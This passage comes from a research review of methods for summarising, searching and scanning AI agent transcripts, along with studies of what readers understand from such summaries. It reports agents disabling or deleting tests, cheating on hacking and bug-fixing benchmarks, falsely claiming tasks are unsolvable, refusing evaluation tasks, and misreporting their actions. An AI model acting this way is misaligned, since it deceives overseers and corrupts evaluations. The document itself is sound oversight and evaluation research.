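Rare behaviour is especially likely to be lost when a model summarises other summaries. Suppose 50 of ten thousand runs contain a disabled test, and 35 of the summaries of those runs (70%) mention it clearly. If a model then combines the summaries 200 at a time into 50 reports, each report covers fewer than one clear mention on average. A model looking for common patterns will probably leave it out. The developer can avoid this loss by having the first-level model answer a fixed question about every run, such as whether the agent disabled a test, and counting the answers with ordinary code. The count would still miss cases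 that the first-level model overlooked.

The second level can also produce conclusions that are too strong. In *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, Li and Storhaug (2026) had a model summarise runs by three agents that looked for security fixes, compare the agents on each task, and then summarise the comparisons. According to the final summary, the agent built on Llama (70 billion parameters) beat the one built on Qwen (235 billion) because it followed verification procedures more strictly. But the ten tasks were randomly sampled from tasks the Qwen agent had failed, so it was bound to look worse. In the first prompt, they also told the model whether each run had succeeded and asked it why, which invites a plausible story. They present this as a demonstration and did not measure whether the explanation was correct.

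### Checking a summary against the transcript

The most common safeguard is to cite the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives each passage of a run a permanent identifier, so that a claim can point to the exact passage. Reports in Transluce's tool Docent cite the runs behind each claim, but each stage of the analysis can cite only the items it received directly. If the last stage receives summaries, its citations lead to those summaries, and the reader has to go back through the earlier stages to reach the transcript.

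*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) tested how much exact references help. Its system breaks the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled and what evidence supports this, with a pointer to the exact log entry. Ordinary code discards any proposal without a valid pointer. The model then writes the summary from the resulting table, without rereading the log.

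They compared this with two simpler methods that used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one, the model summarised the log directly. In the other, it filled in the whole table in a single attempt and then wrote from that. Human annotators judged the results, and the table shows how many summaries they rated positively, counting "partially" faithful as positive:

| Method | Summaries | Faithful | Complete | Good overall |
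|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the log | 26 | 54% | 73% | 31% |
| From a table filled in at one attempt | 31 | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| From a table with checked pointers | 32 | 100% | 94% | 97% |

The middle row helps explain the improvement. The table that the model filled in at one attempt matched only 6% of what people had recorded from the same logs, compared with 82% for the table with checked pointers. Most summaries written from the poor table were still faithful, but about half were incomplete. Limiting the writer to a table seems to reduce invented content, but the table must also be good to prevent omissions. The size of the benefit for coding agents is unknown, because these were question-answering tasks and a stronger model might do better without a table.

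A correct citation can be misleading if the evidence doesn't establish the claim. For example, a link to the edited code doesn't show that "all tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking such a claim to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if there is no such action. This would have exposed the report about tests that the agent never ran.

Another option is to place an excerpt beside each claim, which combines the two kinds of summary. Admoni and colleagues propose joining text with video in future work but have not tested it. A case from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it could help. A web agent ordering food logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A picture of the cart beside the claim would have made the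 error easier to see. A claim about what an agent usually does would still need a count.

A second reader can check the summary for mistakes before a person sees it. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for agents, includes a prompt instructing a model to search hard for any claim the sources don't support. Another prompt is for checking whether a digest is faithful, and it states that this is not a check for completeness. Both checks would probably pass every line in the example of the disabled test, because the problem there is what the summaries leave out.

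Models also judge more leniently than people do. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a model found support for 67% of the claims, while a person found support for 36%. Vineis and colleagues had a model and human annotators rate 23 summaries written directly from the log. The model rated 83% of them good overall, while the annotators rated 22% good. The model was more useful when it compared summaries with the carefully built table. It caught 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. Li and Storhaug recommend having several agents cross-check the analysis, which would help only if the agents do not share this leniency.

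### Easier to grasp or only more convincing

The SySLLM study is good evidence that people like written summaries and find them clear, but it does not show that they understand an agent better after reading one. The study by Vineis and colleagues gives reason for caution, since annotators rated 73% of the directly written summaries complete although nearly half were unfaithful. A reader without the log could not tell which ones to distrust.

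Admoni (2026) argues in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to assess whether it matches the agent's behaviour. For example, "turned left at the wall" is easy to check against a recording, but "follows a cautious strategy", though easier to remember, could fit almost any recording.

People can draw false conclusions from a few genuine clips, and long logs are hard to follow, so neither is necessarily safer than a written summary. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of questions about coding runs correctly with a redesigned display of the steps, compared with 76% with the ordinary log. Some processing of the log clearly helps, but that display still showed the steps of a single run, so the result does not carry over to a paragraph summarizing a thousand runs.

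For language-model agents, written summaries and selected excerpts differ less than text and video do, because a transcript excerpt is itself text. Nobody appears to have repeated the SySLLM comparison with these agents by giving one group a written account and another group selected excerpts, then testing what each group could predict.

A developer can treat each sentence of a summary as a hypothesis and test it. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) convert written explanations of a policy into explicit rules that they can evaluate. "Turns towards the nearest key" becomes a prediction about the agent's next move, and we can count how often it is right. To test the claim that a coding agent confirms its fixes by running the tests, a developer can check in every run whether the agent ran the tests after its last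 edit and whether they were all still enabled.

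## Searching for a behaviour and comparing two agents

A developer can choose what to look for, such as whether the agent ran tests after its last edit, and check every run for it. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips using a formula, so they may not answer a viewer's particular question. If a driving agent has a dangerous habit in one lane, the five clips ranked most important might not show that lane.

### How ASQ-IT finds a clip

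*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system in which people ask for the clips they want. The user fills in menus for how a clip should start, how it should end and what should change or stay the same in between. For a simulated four-lane highway, the menus cover the car's lane and its position relative to other cars, which allows 30,000 different queries. In pilot studies, people typed requests in their own words, but requests like "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague for a program to search for.

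ASQ-IT turns the menu choices into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time. It uses a version of the logic for finite sequences, such as clips. The formula is built from predicates, which are true or false in each frame. For example, lane-1 is true if the agent's car is in the top lane, and behind is true if another car is ahead of it in the same lane. An expert chooses the predicates in advance and writes the code that computes them.

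Suppose a user wants to see the agent start in lane 1 behind another car, get clear of other cars at some point, and finish in lane 4. The formula is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "eventually" and G means "always from here on". The part in brackets describes the first frame. The middle part requires at least one frame in which the agent is not behind a car. The last part requires the agent to reach lane 4 and stay there until the clip ends.

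Here is an invented recording of eight frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

To search it, ASQ-IT builds an automaton from the formula. This is a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and keeps track of how much of the formula the frames have satisfied. The search then has three steps:

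1. Read forwards until some clip that ends at the current frame satisfies the formula. This happens at frame 7, where the agent first reaches lane 4.
2. Read backwards from frame 7 with a reversed automaton until the clip is complete. Frames 6 and 5 can't be the start because the agent isn't in lane 1. Frame 4 can.
3. Return frames 4 to 7, then continue the search from frame 8.

The search took about 0.2 seconds per query, less time than it took to make the videos. It needs recordings and predicates but no action values, so it suits transcripts better than HIGHLIGHTS does. If every step of a coding agent's run had a label, a developer could search for runs in which a test fails and the agent submits its work without another edit, though the main difficulty would be getting reliable labels.

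### What people did with it

The first user study tested whether people without training in logic could use the queries. The analysis included 38 of the 40 people recruited. They answered six multiple-choice questions matching queries with clips or descriptions. About 90% chose correctly on four of the six questions, whereas random guessing would average 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

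In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a hidden fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, while five browsed 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. All of them saw two example clips, proposed possible triggers, and then used their system to check those triggers. Identifying the exact trigger earned 3 points.

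| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Had the exact trigger among their first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but the groups were tiny and had very different starting scores, so some of the change may be chance. The scoring also exaggerates the change. Students got 2 points if their first ideas included the right trigger among others, but their final answer had to be a single trigger, which could not score 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV students started with 2, so their scores had to change.

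The way the students worked is more convincing. To check whether lane 2 alone triggers the fault, a student needs clips of the agent in lane 2 with no car below it. The eight students with ASQ-IT could ask for these clips, and six of them revised their first ideas. Only one of the other five did, and that student said that even 100 videos of the behaviour wouldn't help "because I need to refute".

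A search returns only clips that match the query. One student asked for clips that ended in lane 1, partly to see whether the agent would crash on the way there, and the experimenter had to explain that the system would never show clips in which the agent failed to reach the lane. To find out how often a situation leads to a crash, a user can search for the situation alone and count the crashes. Searching for the situation and the crash together would return only crashes, which would make it look as if the situation always led to one. Similarly, a developer who suspects that a coding agent deletes tests whenever they fail would need to search for failing tests alone and count the deletions.

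### Building a scanner for refusals

For transcripts, a scanner often takes the place of a predicate. The guide by Dubois and colleagues, published in April 2026, sets out seven steps for building and using one in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed with Meridian Labs:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Put the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
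3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into signals that a scanner can detect.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Compare its results with human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun tasks that the agent refused.

The guide's running example is the set of hacking challenges in which models refused key steps. The first scanner searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but reading its results showed that models refused in many other ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words.

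The next version gave each whole transcript to a language model, which sorted it into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). Dubois and colleagues considered stopping the scan at the first sign of refusal, but an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its role in the prompt.

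They then compared the scanner with labels that a researcher had assigned by hand, using a validation set of about a quarter of the data. It scored 99.0% accuracy on the four categories and an F1 of 0.998 on whether there was a refusal at all. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

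These are excellent scores, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the guide warns that scanners can do worse on subtler behaviour.

During validation, Dubois and colleagues found that some models had abandoned the task and claimed that it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same validation set again. Because they had already used that set to revise the definition, agreement on it is weak evidence of how the scanner performs on new transcripts, and a fresh set would have been better. The new definition may also blur the distinction between lack of skill and unwillingness that prompted the analysis. The scanner could now count an agent as unwilling when it tried hard but wrongly concluded that a challenge was impossible.

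### Searching and rerunning with Docent

Transluce's tool Docent lets a developer describe a behaviour in a rubric, a set of written criteria that a language model applies to each transcript. Its current version uses an analysis plan, a short program that a coding agent writes and the developer can inspect. Some steps in the plan are database queries, which are fast and give the same answer every time, and others, called readings, use a language model.

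For example, a query might select 100 runs. A language model then reads each one separately and reports whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. Another query gathers the 100 answers into a list, and a single call to the model groups them by cause. The categories come from the data, as with clustering, but they cover only the behaviour the developer asked about.

A search can find a likely cause of failure without showing how much it matters. The early version of Docent described in *Introducing Docent* (2025) therefore also supported counterfactual interventions, in which users change the agent's actions or environment to see how the outcome would have differed. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* used Docent to find that agents on InterCode, another set of hacking tasks, were calling software packages that were not installed. Adding the packages raised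 GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The transcripts alone could not have shown the size of this gain, because some runs that lacked a package might have failed anyway.

### What two government institutes found

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (AISI, 2025) examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. Staff first read some failed runs, then measured how common the problems were. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these the model wrote almost nothing but versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered this refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

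A keyword search was enough to count these refusals because the model repeated nearly the same sentence. AISI also used a language model to tag messages for subtler behaviour, such as giving up or asking the user for help, but did not validate the tags, so those results are less certain.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, searched its old transcripts for cheating, meaning solutions that exploit a gap between what a test is supposed to measure and how it works. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three language models review each transcript, together with its score and information about the intended solution. Each gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of at least 5 counts as a detection. A person then checked every reported case of successful cheating. The shares below come from the overview by Hamin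 and Edelman (2025), and the counts from CAISI's detailed results:

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% (4 runs) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% (2 runs) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% (5 runs) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Caused the required damage without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

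These are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one challenge, and none succeeded.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) later counted all attempts to cheat on hacking tasks, successful or not, and found that every model tested had tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). CAISI's figures cover only successful cheating, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't show that cheating has become far more common.

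The counts also depend on the rules, because a scanner can hardly apply a rule consistently if the people who wrote it have not decided what it forbids. CAISI had told agents not to look up additional details of a vulnerability, but considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer rules reduced false alarms.

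### From flagged runs to the true rate

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent deletes a test in 1% of 10,000 runs. A scanner with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would flag 90 of the 100 runs with a deletion, but also 198 of the 9,900 runs without one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deleted a test | 90 | 10 | 100 |
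| Agent did not | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged runs contain the behaviour, a precision of 31%. Reporting the flagged share, 2.88%, as the prevalence would give nearly three times the true figure.

If the error rates are known, the true prevalence p is easy to recover. The flagged share is made up of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

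Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

which here is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, the true 1%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. The estimate falls to 0.4% if the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and rises to 1.6% if she assumes 1.5%. Measuring a 2% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 hand-labelled transcripts that don't contain the behaviour.

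The correction matters much less for common behaviour. With the same error rates, a flagged share of 14.1%, like GPT-5.4's, would become 13.8%. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases, but they are lower bounds only if false alarms are rarer than misses. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, but does not report how many remained.

When a behaviour is rare, it often takes less work to read all the flagged runs, as CAISI did with successful cheating. The developer would find the 90 real cases among the 288 flagged runs and divide by the recall of 0.90 to estimate a total of 100. She wouldn't need to know the false-positive rate, but she would still need to know the recall.

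Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the runs that the scanner did not flag. This check is important but inefficient here, because only 10 of the 9,712 unflagged runs contain the behaviour. A random sample of 500 would miss all 10 about 59% of the time. AISI instead tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found. This provides more cases to test on, but it may overstate recall if the examples people notice are also easier for the monitor to detect.

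Existing collections of labelled runs can also help. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 2,690 runs checked by hand. Of these, 1,676 (62%) contain behaviour such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring or deliberately doing badly. Our scanner has a precision of 31% on the developer's own runs, but it would have a precision of about 99% on a collection with that mix, because far more of the runs are real cases. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better to new transcripts, but only if the transcripts are similar.

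### Showing where two agents disagree

Another common question is how two agents differ. HIGHLIGHTS makes a separate summary for each agent, and two competent agents may do the same thing in the states that both consider most important. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore look for states in which the agents would act differently:

1. Run one agent, the Leader, and ask the other, the Disagreer, what it would do in each state.
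2. When their choices differ, let the Disagreer continue on its own for a few moves and record the result.
3. Return the Disagreer to the state where they parted, and let it follow the Leader until the next disagreement.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed, because the Leader determines which states come up.
5. Rank the disagreements by consequence and show the top five.

For the ranking, they rescale each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled action value there, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values. The importance of a disagreement is

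|V(state the Leader reaches) − V(state the Disagreer reaches)|

after the same number of moves, which was five in Frogger. Suppose the agents value the Leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7 and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. If they part to overtake a car on different sides and end up in equally good positions, it is 0, and the summary will probably leave the disagreement out.

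In the first study, 74 people compared three Frogger agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreement summaries picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent jumping between logs, which seems to have misled people by making it look indecisive. However, the disagreement clips showed both agents on the same screen, while HIGHLIGHTS gave each agent its own video, so some of the benefit may have come from this difference in display.

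The second study's results were less clear. It asked 45 people which of two driving agents showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of agents, people did significantly better with disagreement summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS, mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane. For the other pair, disagreement summaries had no significant advantage. This is perhaps to be expected, because a large disagreement shows how much the agents' different choices matter but gives little information about how either agent usually behaves.

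### Comparing language-model agents

Disagreement summaries require putting both agents in the same state. In the highway simulator, that takes only a saved set of positions and speeds. The state of a language-model agent includes the text of its run so far, so two runs are in different states as soon as their wording differs. Even if we compare only the agents' actions, the runs soon diverge. If the agents choose equivalent actions 80% of the time, the chance that they have done so at every step is 11% after ten steps and 1% after twenty. Different actions also return different files and error messages, which lead to further differences. Two runs of the same agent diverge too, because the model usually samples its output at random.

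One alternative is to compare whole runs of the same task. Docent users can query for tasks on which one model does worse than another, and a language model then describes how a successful run differs from a failed one. Transluce used this method to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the earlier GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench.

Chance can easily produce such pairs. Suppose two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task. If each agent runs once per task, the first will succeed and the second will fail on about 25 of 100 tasks. A language model asked to explain these 25 cases will probably offer an explanation for each. Running each agent several times per task would show which differences in success are real.

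A developer can also get closer to a disagreement summary by taking the first few steps of one agent's run, restoring the files, and letting each agent continue from there. Because there are no action values, the developer has to run both agents many times from each chosen point to measure the consequences of a disagreement. With ten points and 20 runs per agent from each, this takes 400 runs. The test is also artificial for the agent that did not write the opening steps, because it has to continue from plans and mistakes it might never have made. Reversing the roles, as Amitai and Amir do, would at least spread this disadvantage evenly.

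A language model can also read summaries from two collections and describe how they differ. It might propose that the new agent runs fewer tests, reads more files before editing and apologises more often. A scanner can then count how often each agent does these things. The count should use new runs, because any two samples will differ in some ways by chance, and the model will find those differences too.

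The scanner also has to work equally well on both agents. If each agent cheats in 10% of runs, but the scanner catches 90% of one agent's cheating and 60% of the other's, the two will appear to cheat in 9% and 6% of runs, even with no false alarms. A scanner validated on last year's model could easily catch a different share of the cheating by a new model that writes differently.

### Faults that nobody thought to look for

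Directed search is much more efficient when the developer knows what to look for. In the deleted-tests example, reading the 288 flagged runs finds 90 cases, while 288 random runs would include about three. But the random runs would also have about a 95% chance of including at least one case of any other fault that occurs in 1% of runs, though the reader might not notice it.

The search tool can also limit the questions users can ask. In the ASQ-IT study, three of the eight students suspected things that had not come up in the first task, such as the agent's speed, but the menus had no option for speed. Written rubrics are more flexible, but someone still has to think of the behaviour to look for.

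Reviewers can search for a fault without knowing exactly what form it will take. CAISI gave its reviewer models an "other" category for cheating that fitted none of the known types. It also found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers, for example by asking them to flag every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Such a rule can catch a new way of cheating, but it also flags many agents that found a legitimate solution of their own. Dubois and colleagues suggest similar clues, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, or agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. AISI found how widespread one model's refusals were by investigating why so many of its transcripts were the same unusual length.

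The choice of transcripts also affects what a reader can find. AISI's first manual review covered only failed runs, which was a sensible way to find refusals and broken tools but could not reveal an agent that passed by cheating. Amitai and colleagues imagine people starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using ASQ-IT to explore what they notice. For transcripts, a random sample of both passes and failures could give that general impression, perhaps with a few examples from each cluster.

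A search can also start from a problem that other people have reported. Users of SWE-bench Verified had reported that agents could find future bug fixes in a project's version history, so CAISI searched its own transcripts for this. It found that Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in some runs, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Because the SWE-bench project publishes transcripts from its leaderboard, outsiders could also check how much the loophole affected the published scores.

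## What people understand after reading a summary

Researchers select clips, cluster steps and write summaries so that a person will understand an agent better. To find out whether the person does, they have run experiments that ask quite different questions, and a summary that helps with one question may be useless for another. At least four abilities go by the name of understanding:

| Ability | A developer's question about a coding agent | How researchers tested it with small agents |
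|---|---|---|
| Picking the better agent | Which of these two should I use? | Choose which Pac-Man player should play on your behalf |
| Predicting actions | What will it do if a test fails after its last edit? | Choose the agent's next move in situations outside the summary |
| Naming priorities | Does it put passing the tests ahead of keeping the change small? | Rank the rewards the agent seeks, or pick the objects that matter most to it |
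| Knowing when to step in | Should I stop it before it runs this command? | Say whether you would take control in a given situation |

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who sees one Pac-Man player walk into a ghost may correctly choose the other player without being able to predict either player's moves. Liking a summary and feeling confident after reading it are separate from these abilities and much easier to measure.

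The experiments with small agents used games and simple simulators, mostly with lay participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experiments with language-model agents mostly recruited developers and other experienced users, and few of them tested any of the four abilities.

### Picking the better agent

Amir and Amir's three Pac-Man players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so the right answer for each pair was the player with the higher average. In the first experiment, 40 people compared each pair three times, once with HIGHLIGHTS clips, once with clips of random moments and once with clips from the start of play. The clips did not show the score.

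The odds of a correct choice, p/(1 − p) for a probability p, were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people had chosen correctly half of the time with the other clips, these odds ratios would correspond to 92% and 70% correct with HIGHLIGHTS.

The larger ratio partly reflects how misleading the first clips were. They misled participants most when comparing the strongest and weakest players, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest player took more risks early in the game, since participants often called its play risky. Random clips are a fairer baseline, and HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over them for only one of the three pairs.

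In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips for all three pairs, with an overall odds ratio of 3.06. For HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips, the ratio was 5.15. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the two weaker players (odds ratio 4.2). People explaining that choice often mentioned a clip in which ghosts caught the weakest player. One clip out of five can evidently decide a close comparison, so the size of the advantage may depend on which clips the program happened to find.

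Huber and colleagues repeated the test with neural networks that played the Atari version of Pac-Man. One network learned from the ordinary score, one received rewards only for power pills, and one received a heavy penalty when a ghost caught it. The study had 133 participants in four groups. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries chose the better player in 70% of comparisons, while people who saw clips of randomly sampled states did so in 54%. Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from the random clips about which player was better.

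The other two groups saw the same clips with saliency maps, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. They chose correctly 71% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 65% with random clips. Neither improvement over the same clips without the maps was statistically significant.

No equivalent experiment has turned up for language-model agents. Such an experiment would need a harder question than the Pac-Man one, where participants had to pick the higher-scoring player without seeing the scores. A developer can usually look up how many tasks each agent solves, so she needs a summary to learn about behavior the score doesn't cover, such as a habit of deleting files.

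The warning about first clips probably applies to transcripts too. The opening steps of a coding run are mostly searching and reading, so someone who reads only those steps may confuse a cautious agent with a lost one. The advantage of selected clips over random ones is less certain to apply, because transcripts have no action values, and a selection of failures could hide which agent copes better with danger.

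### Predicting what an agent will do

A summary that helps with prediction has to suit the way its reader generalises. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, turn this idea into a formula. They look for the set T of k states, each with the agent's action, that solves

max ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)  subject to |T| = k

Here π* is the agent's true policy, M is a model of how the reader generalises, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that reader would infer from the summary. ρ measures how similar the two policies are. A state belongs in the summary if seeing it helps the reader predict the agent in other states, and the formula gives no separate weight to the state's importance.

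Lage and colleagues consider two kinds of reader. One uses imitation, finding the most similar state in the summary and expecting the agent to take the same action. The other infers which rewards the agent seeks, as in inverse reinforcement learning, then predicts what an agent with those goals would do.

Suppose an agent moves across coloured tiles and steps left onto a blue tile when it could have stepped right onto a red one. An imitator learns to expect a left turn when she sees the same arrangement. A reader who infers goals learns that blue is probably worth more than red, and can apply this anywhere on the grid. In general, each action a that the agent takes in a state s, in preference to another action a′, gives her a constraint:

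w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

The vector w contains the unknown reward for each feature, such as a tile colour. The vector μ(s, a) contains how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter after taking action a in state s, with later encounters counting for less. Each constraint on w rules out some possible rewards. For a reader who infers the rewards, the program chooses short trajectories that together rule out as much as possible. For a reader who imitates the agent, the program adds one state at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the reader's expected mistakes on the remaining states.

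The experiment had 147 participants. About half studied an agent that treated simulated HIV patients, choosing whether to give each of two drugs on the basis of six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and drugs, so medical knowledge was little help. The other participants studied an agent in a 9 × 9 world of coloured tiles. Everyone saw a summary for one kind of reader and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

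| Task | Summary for imitators | Summary for readers who infer goals | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Coloured tiles | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the medical task, 78% of people described comparing cases and only one described inferring goals. The summary designed for comparing cases therefore suited most people, and it worked significantly better than the other summary. In the tile world, 27% described inferring goals and 15% described comparing cases, while the rest were too vague to classify. The people who inferred goals scored 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who compared cases, but people chose their own approach, so those who inferred goals may have understood the task better. Even for them, the summary designed for inferring goals worked no better than the other one.

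The medical result may also overstate the benefit of a suitable summary, because the nine states that participants had to predict separated the two kinds of summary more than ordinary states would. Lage and colleagues tested both kinds on simulated readers. On those nine states, a simulated imitator was right 67% of the time with the suitable summary and 33% with the other. Over all the medical states outside the summary, the figures were 89% and 76%. The participants' gain of 12 percentage points would therefore probably be smaller on a typical sample of states.

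Lage and colleagues suspect that when people read a summary of an agent doing an unfamiliar task, they predict its behaviour by comparing cases. Developers know what a coding agent is supposed to achieve, so they may be more inclined to infer its goals from a summary. If so, the most useful excerpts would show the agent choosing between conflicting aims, for example in a run where it could either fix the code or weaken the test. This is a guess, because no known study has had people read a summary of a language-model agent and then predict what it would do in new situations.

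Such a study would have to give participants a few possible actions to choose from, because nobody can predict the exact text of a command. It would also need questions whose correct answers are evenly balanced. If an agent runs the tests after its last edit in 90% of runs, a person who always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time without knowing when the agent skips them. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing test states so that each of the agent's actions was the right answer equally often.

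### Naming an agent's priorities

Huber and colleagues also asked people to select up to three objects, such as power pills or ghosts, that mattered most to each Pac-Man player's strategy. People gained points for right choices and lost points for wrong ones. Those who saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scored 2.5 points on average over the three players, compared with 1.5 for those who saw random clips. Among people who also saw saliency maps, the gap was wider, with 2.55 points for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 0.73 for random clips. Better clips helped people select the right objects, but saliency maps did not.

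The maps may have helped people describe a strategy in their own words, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, descriptions scored 2.13 with the maps and 1.50 without them. Huber and colleagues suggest that a moving map is hard to follow and people did not know how to interpret it. One participant couldn't tell whether an agent that "looked" around more was better than one that concentrated on a small area.

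Septon and colleagues therefore tried a more explicit explanation of single decisions, called reward decomposition. They trained agents to estimate a separate action value for each kind of reward c, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart shows how much of each type of reward the agent expects from an action. The driving agent was rewarded for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled ones, with or without the bars, and then said which of two rewards the agent favoured, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 participants remained for driving and 159 for Pac-Man.

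The bars improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than random clips only in Pac-Man, and across all agents they did not significantly improve answers once people had the bars. Septon and colleagues note that combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars worked best for some agents with nearly equal priorities. For a driving agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS states and bars, and 44% with random states and bars. In Pac-Man, however, only 31% of people given the combination recognised that one agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, compared with 30% of those given HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

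The bars had an unusual advantage because they nearly showed the answer. They also required special training for the agent, and they can't be used with a typical language-model agent, which has no action values to divide into parts. Choosing better clips might work for such an agent, but the results so far are mixed. It helped in both Pac-Man studies but not in the driving simulator, perhaps because drivers on a simple highway have few ways to behave differently.

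I have found no study that tests whether a summary helps people name a language-model agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues could score participants' answers because they had set the agents' rewards themselves. Researchers could create a similar answer key for a coding agent by giving two copies of the same model different instructions, for example to make the smallest possible change or to finish as fast as possible, and then checking that the copies behaved differently.

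### Knowing when to step in

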